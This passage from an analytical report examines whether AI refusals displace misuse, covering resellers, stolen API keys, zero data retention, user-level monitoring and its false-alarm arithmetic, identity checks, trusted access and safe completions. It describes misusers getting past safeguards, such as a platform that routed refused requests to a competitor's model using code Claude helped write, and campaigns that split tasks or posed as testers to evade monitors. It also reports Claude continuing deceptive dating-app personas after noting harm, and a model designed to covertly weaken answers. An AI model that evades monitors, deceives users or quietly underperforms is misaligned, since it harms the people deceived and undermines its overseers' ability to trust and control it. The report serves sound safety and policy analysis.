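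A user who switches providers may still be sending requests to the first one. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did something similar. A misuser who left Claude for one of these services could have been using Claude again without knowing it. Anthropic would have received the text from one of thousands of fraudulent accounts rather than from the person's own.

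### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. They also had a reason to hide unrelated to refusals, because they had accessed Claude by getting around controls that block users in countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

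Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. It hid their location by sending traffic through the United States and hid the content of their requests with zero data retention. Because its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

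This is some of the best available evidence that refusals can cause displacement. The researchers, the platform and the regional restrictions were the same for every request, and whether Claude would refuse determined which requests went elsewhere. But the platform already hid its users and their requests from Anthropic, so the refusals can't explain why it did so. If the competitor kept ordinary logs, the diverted requests might have become easier to review.

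The operator regained access within days of the account bans, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. A test of the new version failed if a request that Claude normally refuses reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Later papers on the chikungunya research, which Claude helped edit, described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

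In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. The plan included work on mutations associated with airborne spread. Such research can help public health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but it can also show someone how to create one.

All of these exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic had given its older models looser biology safeguards because tests showed that they couldn't meaningfully help an expert with dangerous work. It attributes the researcher's choice of models to the stronger classifiers on its more capable ones. Anthropic judged that Claude gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and developing ideas for studies, and that a more capable model would have helped much more.

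If Anthropic is right about the cause, the refusals worked well, even though they moved this researcher's work to another model. That model was less useful, and its requests still reached Anthropic, so the company kept a record of them and could act on it. Much of this benefit depended on the researcher staying with Claude instead of running an open-weight model privately.

In the other three cases, the safeguards allowed the work by design. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade immunity. Another researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, to find painkillers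 and other medicines. The catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis.

The last researcher was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague, and the reports concealed which bacterial toxin and viral proteins the work involved. The classifier had let the work proceed largely unimpeded, so the vagueness may not have been a response to refusals, even though it resembles the hard-to-audit misuse that the redistribution claim predicts. The reports were meant for other readers, and the researcher may have been hiding the details from them rather than from Anthropic. Anthropic cites the case as an example of researchers inadvertently disclosing secrets to an AI provider.

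These five cases also give little idea of how common such work is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Resellers, stolen keys and zero data retention

Several of these users reached Claude through someone else's account. A reseller buys or steals access to a model and passes on its customers' requests, while a stolen API key lets a misuser send requests as if they came from the key's owner. Each method conceals something different from zero data retention:

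| Method | What it hides | From whom | Who may still see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The customer's identity and location | The model's provider | The provider and the reseller |
| Stolen API key | The misuser's identity, behind the owner's | The provider, and the owner until something looks wrong | The provider |
| Zero data retention | The text of past requests | The provider's reviewers | The customer, if it keeps a copy |

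People can combine these methods, as the chikungunya platform did. A provider that can read a dangerous request without identifying the sender can still recognise the danger, but may be unable to connect the request with the person's earlier ones. For example, the relay used for the smallpox-related application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A reviewer who treated them as one user would have seen a confusing mixture of projects.

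Stolen keys can make a misuser look like an established business. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for a month, switching among them so that the traffic blended with the owners' own. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks.

Refusals explain little of why criminals steal access to Claude. Anthropic lists three things criminals gain from stolen access: something to sell, computing power somebody else pays for, and a way to hide. They would want all of these even if Claude never refused anything. Resellers also serve people in countries such as China, where Anthropic offers no service. A stolen key doesn't switch off a model's refusals, although it may help if the owner has permission to use the model for sensitive work.

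One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group of resellers advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic passwords to sell to other resellers. Some resellers save conversations and sell them to companies that train models. A misuser who uses a reseller to avoid one company's logs may therefore create several new records, though safety investigators probably won't see them.

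### Disguise without a refusal

Disguises are not rare where nothing has been refused, so refusals are probably not the main reason that people hide misuse. In April 2026, for example, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of over 20 dating apps. During two weeks, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who believed the service was entirely human. The studio mixed in real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reduce suspicion.

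No single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money, and the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companionship app. Claude stayed in character in almost all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it identified a harm in its reasoning, for example when someone disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway.

The studio did not switch to harmless-looking requests after a refusal. Its product was flirtatious conversation, which looks the same on a legitimate app. Its most elaborate concealment was aimed at the Apple and Google staff who review apps before release. The studio also used other companies' models to make images and suggest replies, because each suited a different task.

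A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked Claude for help with price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each task looked mundane on its own, but the buyer's emails hid the final customer to deceive suppliers and get around European export controls.

A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group behind it attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, with Claude doing 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators claimed from the start to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and their software gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

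Anthropic records no refusal that led the operators to do this. But they presumably knew that Claude would decline an open request to spy on a government, and they prepared for it. People can therefore change their behaviour because they expect a refusal, even if no refusal appears in the logs. A study that looked only at what users did after a refusal would underestimate the effect of refusals.

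The disguise worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity then exposed it. Splitting the work hid the purpose of each task, but the number of tasks was still visible. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far faster than a person could.

### Who appears in the record

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk by who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

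Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from their risk score, it correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This makes it harder to argue that refusals are worthwhile only if they stop skilled people. Talos found that skill largely determined what people could achieve with AI, but it measured the quality of what they built, while Guru and colleagues included potential harm and the model's own contribution.

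The most dangerous users often looked ordinary. The group behind the espionage campaign had the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 types of attack technique, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out because its software linked these techniques into a largely automated operation. A reviewer looking for unusual requests could easily have missed it.

This evidence doesn't show what the 832 users did after a refusal, and they aren't a random sample of misusers. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which favours people who were very active and left a readable record. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

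Published cases have the same problem in a stronger form. Someone who asks one bad question, gets a refusal and gives up leaves investigators almost nothing to write about. Someone who continues but hides well may never come to their attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider refuses 1,000 misusers:

| After the refusal | Misusers | Chance of a published case | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
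| Stops | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Continues openly | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Continues in disguise | 100 | 10% | 10 |

In 50 of the 58 published cases, the refused user continued, which suggests a persistence rate of 86% when the actual rate is 20%. Half of the users who continued used disguise, but it appears in only a fifth of the published cases where someone continued. The record would therefore exaggerate how often refused misusers persist and understate how often those who persist use disguise.

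Anthropic selected notable cases, and an ingenious disguise makes a case more notable, so these cases may overstate how often refused users disguise their requests, but they could also understate it. None of the cases describes a project that ended with a refusal. We would expect that from this kind of selection even if most people stop when refused, so it is almost no evidence about whether refusals deter misuse.

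Using several kinds of evidence helps a little. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), one of Google's regular updates on how attackers use AI, reported that attackers were becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware. The May update drew on evidence from Gemini and from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Investigators who start with a victim can find an attacker who used another company's model or a private one. They still can't find attacks that nobody noticed, or people who gave up before attacking anyone.

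The companies also have an interest in how their cases look. Anthropic can present a researcher's use of weaker models as a success for its safeguards, and a security company such as Cisco has reason to emphasise that customers need their own protection. The facts can still be correct, but these interests matter most where the report has to infer a motive, such as why the bird flu researcher chose Haiku.

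None of the cases has a control group, so we can't tell what a refusal changed by comparing refused users with similar users whose requests the model answered. The chikungunya platform comes close to allowing this comparison because it treated requests differently depending on whether Claude would refuse them. In the other case, Zhipu's employees gave their reason for leaving Fable. Both cases show that refusals can cause a determined organisation to change models, but we can't tell from them what share of refused misusers would do the same. Both organisations also had the staff and money to use several models at once.

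## Auditing users instead of single requests

In several of these cases, no single request looked harmful, and the misuse was visible only in an account's activity over days or weeks. The third premise of the redistribution claim, that displaced misuse is harder to audit, may therefore hold partly because of how providers check requests today. Providers cannot audit a model that someone runs privately. But a misuser who splits a project into harmless-looking questions on a hosted service still sends the provider every question. A reviewer could recognise the project if the provider kept the questions, knew they came from one person and could pick that person out from everyone else.

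### From a request to a ban

User-level monitoring starts by linking requests to a user. The account is the obvious link, but payment details, internet addresses and timing can also suggest that two accounts belong to the same person.

Software then scores the requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes an activation classifier, which monitors a model's internal activity and uses little enough compute to run on every request. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test on hacking. A monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the classifier slowed the model's output by 0.6%. Its training examples came from automated attacks and outside suppliers, so it may perform worse against real misusers.

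Next, the provider combines the scores. A busy account may contain thousands of messages, so a model can select the most suspicious ones or summarise what the user seems to be doing. Brown and colleagues found that this improved detection, though it still often missed split questions.

Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations across many users instead of within one account. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A model describes each conversation in a few words, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from Clio's results, describes further precautions. Clio deletes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a model then grades each remaining summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

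Clio's grouping of similar questions can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody thought to look for, as long as many people are doing it, but it's poorly suited to finding one careful person. The robot builder's questions about batteries, motors and sensors would fall into three groups, each full of similar questions from unrelated people. If a rare question formed its own group, Clio would probably delete the group for being too small.

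Human reviewers usually make the serious decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who examine a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user. OpenAI can also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

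These steps can fail even after the software has found the right account. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Canada. Reviewers banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as OpenAI later wrote to the Canadian government. About eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

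She had also got around the ban with a second account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it only after the police named her. The ban had moved her to an account on OpenAI's own service that the company didn't know was hers. By April 2026, OpenAI described its criteria for contacting the police as flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date in the same conversation.

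OpenAI's description of this process gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Anthropic overturned about one ban for every nine or ten appeals in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough sign of its error rate. But many wrongly banned users may never appeal, and the figure does not measure how many misusers Anthropic missed.

### Why most alarms are false

Misusers are rare, so even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers, and its monitor catches 80% of the misusers. The outcome depends on how many of the other 999,900 users it flags by mistake:

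| Innocent users flagged | Misusers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 0.008% of innocent users. The monitor that Alfano and colleagues tested falls far short of this on its own. If each user had one session and the monitor flagged 5% of harmless sessions, it would catch 93 misusers and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

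Suppose checking one flagged user takes half an hour. At a false flag rate of 1%, checking a month's alarms would take about 34 full-time reviewers. At 0.01%, one person could check them in under three weeks. A service with 500 million users and the same share of misusers would need about 17,000 reviewers at the 1% rate and 300 at the 0.01% rate. If the monitor ran monthly and its mistakes were independent, a 1% false flag rate would also mean that 11% of innocent users were flagged at least once a year.

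Providers can reduce the work by checking in stages. If a slower and more careful check cleared 99% of the innocent users flagged by the first one, the share of innocent users flagged would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The reduction would be smaller if the two checks made the same mistakes, which they often will. For example, a professional who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission looks like an attacker in both checks.

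Monitoring a smaller group in which misusers are more common also helps. If all 100 misusers were among 20,000 people who had asked about dangerous viruses, a monitor with a false flag rate of 1% would raise only 199 false alarms, and 29% of its alarms would be correct. But the group would exclude any misuser who never asked anything obviously related to viruses.

How a provider should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At a false flag rate of 1%, automatic blocking would cut off 125 innocent users for every misuser it stopped. That might be justified to prevent a biological weapon but not a petty fraud. Having a person investigate does less harm to innocent users, most of whom would never know it had happened, although a stranger may have read their conversations. An investigation takes time, so the provider may have to pause an account first if the suspected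 harm is severe and imminent.

### Which requests belong together

All of this arithmetic assumes that the provider knows who its users are. Suppose a misuser's project takes 60 requests, each with a 10% chance of looking suspicious, while an ordinary user also sends 60 requests, each with a 1% chance. The monitor raises an alarm when five requests from the same account look suspicious.

If the misuser sends all 60 requests from one account, the chance of an alarm is 73%. For an ordinary user it's 0.03%, so this simple rule works quite well. But if the misuser splits the same requests evenly across six accounts that the provider can't connect, the chance that any of them sets off an alarm falls to 1%, even though the monitor judges each request as accurately as before.

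Linking too many people's requests together causes false alarms. If a provider treats 20 ordinary people at one company as a single user, their combined 1,200 requests have a 99% chance of triggering one. Resellers cause the same problem by sending many customers' requests through one account.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies and found that none could stop misuse while keeping wrongful blocks acceptably rare when the provider can't link a misuser's accounts. Providers therefore need information that isn't in the requests, especially about who is sending them.

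### Identity checks

The most direct way to connect accounts is to ask their owners for identification. Anthropic requires it in some situations, such as before a user can access certain capabilities. *Identity verification on Claude* says that users show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also occasionally asks for government ID and makes no exceptions.

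If every account required ID, a banned user would need someone else's document to return, and a person who wanted six accounts would need six documents. Current ID checks are less of a barrier because people can usually open an account without one. A check also identifies only the account holder, not a business's customers or a thief using the business's API key.

Identity checks reduce privacy by attaching a real name to conversations that may be about illness, sex or politics. Anthropic limits this by leaving the images with Persona, though Anthropic staff can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to use it only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations.

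Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may be unable to use a service that requires an identity check. People in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve may also be unable to use it. Others, such as a dissident who fears that the company's records will leak, have an accepted document but don't want to show it.

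An identity check can displace people who won't identify themselves, much as a refusal does. Misusers and dissidents alike can buy access from a reseller or download an open-weight model. Requiring checks only for the most capable models limits this harm, since people using other models are unaffected. It also focuses the checks on the long, difficult tasks for which open-weight models are the poorest substitute.

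### Trusted access

In trusted access programmes, users verify their identity and answer questions about their work in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one for computer security, with several tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and from OpenAI's overview of its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions |
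|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business check, a description of the work, secure sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, up to 25 users |
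| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

These programmes make auditing easier in more ways than an ID check alone does. The provider has a description of the customer's work, so unrelated requests stand out. Anthropic's Red Team tier covers only people on the team named in the application, which narrows down who could have sent a request. Both companies also limit customers to internal use by default, so a customer can't quietly resell access.

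Several conditions are aimed at stolen keys. Defense Access requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and bans long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, they would have had to steal each replacement key to keep their access that long.

Verification could also reduce false alarms, because security professionals are among the innocent users most likely to trigger them. If professionals caused nine-tenths of the 9,999 false alarms and the provider could rule those out, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and 7% of all alarms would be correct. Providers should still monitor verified users, because an employee can misuse an employer's access and an account with fewer refusals is a more attractive target for thieves.

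This adds paperwork for customers and reduces their privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except organisations with an exemption. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak, and a project that has zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber, the company's strongest specialised model.

The programmes favour established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for the offensive tiers at either company. Daybreak Blue gives them fewer refusals on some models, but the Astra models keep standard safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews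 are taking longer because of high demand.

Biologists have fewer options. The Fable models block life scientists' professional questions. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme for these scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Virologists who haven't been admitted can't yet get past the blocks by proving who they are.

A rejected applicant can still use the ordinary models or switch to an open-weight one, so these programmes may drive away some honest researchers. They may also draw others back, because they give professionals who disguise legitimate questions to avoid refusals a reason to state their purpose openly, and those who use private models a reason to return to a service that keeps records. Neither company has published figures showing which effect is larger.

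### Minimum data retention

A provider can link only the requests it still has, which is why Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from its most capable models.

A 30-day window may be too short. In the earlier example, a misuser who sent the 60 requests from one account over six months would leave about ten in each window. The chance of an alarm in any of the six windows would be 1%, the same as with six unconnected accounts. A longer window would help, and so would keeping a user's scores after deleting the text. Scores reveal less about a person than messages do, but a reviewer with only the scores couldn't check whether they were right.

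Requiring data retention excludes organisations that can't let an outside company keep confidential material. Less than three months after introducing its requirement, Anthropic offered eligible businesses a way around it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes this to objections from business customers, and notes that OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing the month before. This suggests that a provider will struggle to keep a strict rule if customers can move to a competitor without it.

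Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends alerts to the customer instead of to Anthropic's reviewers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide staff to review them. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer knows much better than Anthropic what its staff should be doing. It works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model, because it then receives the warnings about its own conduct.

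In that case, OpenAI can instead act against the customer based on an alert, though its staff still can't read the text. The customer can choose to share the relevant conversations to appeal. With so many false alarms, innocent customers could have to reveal confidential material to clear themselves, which would defeat the purpose of zero retention.

According to OpenAI's API documentation, the company may respond to a severe risk by withdrawing zero retention, with advance notice. It may then keep and review only the content that its classifiers flag, which affects far fewer people than retaining everyone's data. The advance notice spares honest customers a surprise, but it also lets misusers leave before retention begins.

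### Sharing between providers

Even perfect records at one company cover only part of a project if the user works with models from several companies. Anthropic shares information about the operations it disrupts with governments and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. It also hopes its published reports will help other developers recognise the same patterns.

Sharing patterns is relatively harmless because a provider can describe how a fraud works, or list the web addresses that criminals used, without naming a customer. But companies can't use a pattern to identify a person who stops using Claude and opens an ordinary-looking account elsewhere. To do that, they would have to exchange names, payment details or other identifying information.

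At a false flag rate of 0.01%, 56% of the people on a list of flagged users would be innocent. If companies share the list, a mistaken flag that one company might have corrected on appeal could shut someone out of every leading service. The people most at risk are again those whose honest work looks dangerous. A sensible rule would be to share a name only after an investigation has confirmed misuse, and to tell the other companies if the person wins an appeal.

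If all the leading providers shared such a list, a misuser banned by one could no longer switch to another. Misusers could still turn to services outside the arrangement or to privately run models, where the participating providers can't see their requests. Sharing would therefore make displacement less common, but might make the remaining displacement harder to audit.

### The privacy objection

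All these remedies give companies more information about people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compares chat logs to a diary. People ask chatbots how to get abortion pills, protect themselves at a protest or leave an abusive partner. If a company stores such questions, the police will eventually ask for them. American police have already used "keyword" warrants to demand the names of everyone who searched for a particular phrase online.

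User-level monitoring makes this concern stronger because it is meant to infer what someone is planning from many harmless-looking questions. The kind of summary that exposes a weapons project could also expose a pregnancy or a plan to protest that the person never mentioned directly.

People may also change what they ask. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that when users are unsure how confidential their chats are, they either censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses or reveal too much because they wrongly believe nobody is looking. If many honest people moved to private models because of this uncertainty, using a private model would no longer suggest anything about a person, and misusers there would be harder to pick out.

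Providers reply that software does most of the reading. This answers the worry about curious employees, but a court could still order the company to hand over whatever it has stored. Keeping the logs in the customer's own storage gives more protection, since the police would then have to approach the customer. Large businesses can do this, but someone who asks Claude about an illness on a personal account can't. Summaries with the names removed also leave some risk, because the remaining details may identify a person. *CLIOPATRA* examines this weakness in Clio.

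EFF wants companies to minimise the data that the police can reach, insist on a warrant for chat logs, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying and publish how many demands they receive. It doesn't demand that companies keep nothing. A company could meet these conditions and still run a monitor that searches 30 days of logs for signs of a weapons project. The conditions would mainly stop the authorities from using those logs to find everyone who asked about a protest.

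They don't settle when a company should go to the police on its own initiative. In the earlier example, a company that reported every alarm would send the police to 100 innocent people along with 80 misusers, even if its monitor wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000. That is a reason for caution about reporting more users, although the case for doing so is easy to make after Tumbler Ridge. The law is unclear too. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over what responsibility AI companies have to report their users.

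## What refusing, answering and watching each reveal

The redistribution claim's last premise is that the undetected harm added by refusals outweighs the harm they prevent. Nobody has measured either. Besides refusing, a provider that suspects misuse can give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, pass the request to a weaker model, answer in full while it investigates, or ban the account at once.

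| Response | What the misuser gains | What the misuser learns | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | Nothing from this request | This wording crosses the line | The question, and what the user tries next if the user stays |
| Safe partial answer | General background | Roughly where the detail stops | The question, and which missing details the user asks for afterwards |
| Weaker model | The help an older model can give | The request crossed the line, if the provider announces the switch | The whole exchange, since the user can keep working |
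| Answer and investigate | Full help until someone intervenes | Nothing until then | The most, often including targets and methods |
| Ban at once | Nothing more from that account | The provider noticed | Only what the account had already revealed |

A provider can hide which requests it restricts, but only by misleading honest users too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was designed to give less effective answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began openly sending these requests to an older model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reason for the original choice: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Hidden safeguards could be narrower, with few false positives.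 A misuser who can't tell a weakened answer from a poor one doesn't learn which requests are restricted, but an honest engineer may waste a day on the same answer.

According to OpenAI, a run of suspicious requests on some GPT-5.6 models can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends. Some versions of the warning shown to users mention "multiple flags" for possible biological or cybersecurity risk. A misuser who reads this learns that OpenAI is judging the account as a whole, and so has a reason to open another one.

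OpenAI comes closest to answering requests and investigating them with the API models it rates most capable at hacking. *Cybersecurity checks* says OpenAI may suspend a customer's access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer labels its own users, OpenAI can suspend just one of them, after human review and warnings. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests. The models are trained to refuse some requests in both cases, but OpenAI adds blocks where it can't review the text later, so refusing and auditing can partly replace each other.

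### Do refusals destroy warnings?

One argument against refusals is that they make planned misuse harder to detect. People who ask openly for help with a crime reveal what they intend. After a refusal, they learn not to ask that way again, so the provider loses warnings that could have prevented harm.

Open requests can be informative. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server controlling its malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these to disrupt the campaign. If Gemini had refused to discuss anything related to malware from the start, the Iranian group might never have shared the script.

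But Gemini had refused some of the group's earlier requests, and the group had responded by posing as students and authors. The refusals led the group to lie about its purpose but not to be more careful. Most users in the Talos logs likewise relied on a simple claim of permission and did not hide the target. Anthropic found that one of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters had exposed the address of his own server and several access tokens.

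Monitoring can also teach people to hide. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that sophisticated actors know providers are looking for dangerous uses, and rely on the ambiguity of biology for "plausible deniability". They would have the same reason to do so if Claude answered every question. People would also learn about a policy of answering and investigating once the first misusers lost their accounts or went to court. That could make others more cautious, as the undercover operation at Hansa may have done.

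A request stays on record after it is refused, and one blocked request led Anthropic to the chikungunya platform. A company can also keep reporting what users send about a subject its models refuse entirely. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The total doesn't separate refused requests from other material.

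The provider may lose the later requests, which could show how far a project has got or who else is involved. Their value depends on whether anyone acts on them. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later told the Canadian government that under its current rules it would refer the shooter's account. More conversations might have strengthened the case for calling the police, but a lower threshold for referral would have been enough.

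The shooter moved to a second account after the ban. This is the best argument for investigating users before banning them, or at least for starting an investigation when they are banned, but it isn't a reason to answer their questions.

Even if answering brought in more warnings, the provider would have to act on them in time. In the invented example used earlier, refusals left 66.6 undetected successes among 1,000 misusers. If the provider answered everyone, 600 would succeed if nobody stopped them, so investigators would have to catch 89% of them in time to do equally well. Among the 100 skilled misusers alone, catching 43% would be enough. A provider might therefore do better to answer the skilled misusers and watch them, but it would first have to identify them.

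For the worst harms, even a high detection rate may not be enough. If one answer supplies the missing step in a weapons project, nobody can take it back, and detecting the misuse a week later may do little to prevent the harm.

### Harms that are slow and repeated

The intelligence argument is stronger for crimes that do a little damage many times over. Suppose a fraud ring cheats one person a day for 200 days. If a provider refuses to help, the ring switches to a less capable model and cheats 20% fewer people, or 160. If the provider instead answers for 20 days while it investigates, 20 people lose money during that time, and another 180 will unless the investigation shuts the ring down. With p as the chance of a shutdown, the two policies do equal harm when

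20 + 180(1 − p) = 160,

which gives p of about 22%. Above that, watching does less harm than refusing. Banks may also be able to recover some of the money, which makes the cost of waiting smaller still.

The 20 victims could fairly complain, though, that the provider kept helping with a fraud it suspected. The provider can limit its help by giving the ring less useful answers while it investigates, for example from a weaker model. It can still trace the operation as long as the ring keeps sending queries. This is harder to do in secret now that Anthropic has promised to announce when it switches models.

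Hacking can be worse than the slow, repeated harm it often looks like. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen mail. Investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. By then it had taken mail from at least eight and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Victims can't change a national identity or the contents of a diplomat's letters the way they can change a stolen password.

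### From hard refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. Previously, its models complied or refused depending on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about lighting fireworks from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for exactly the same information. Someone trying to misuse such a model could therefore get a full answer by rewording the request.

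With safe completion, OpenAI assesses the model's answer instead of the user's question. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. OpenAI's test for harm is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions.

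During training, a grading model gives each answer a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the two multiplied together:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with useful references might also score 1 for safety but 0.6 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. An informative refusal can also score highly, because helpfulness includes offering the user a safe alternative.

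OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was a better model in other ways too, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made that model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about equally safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime.

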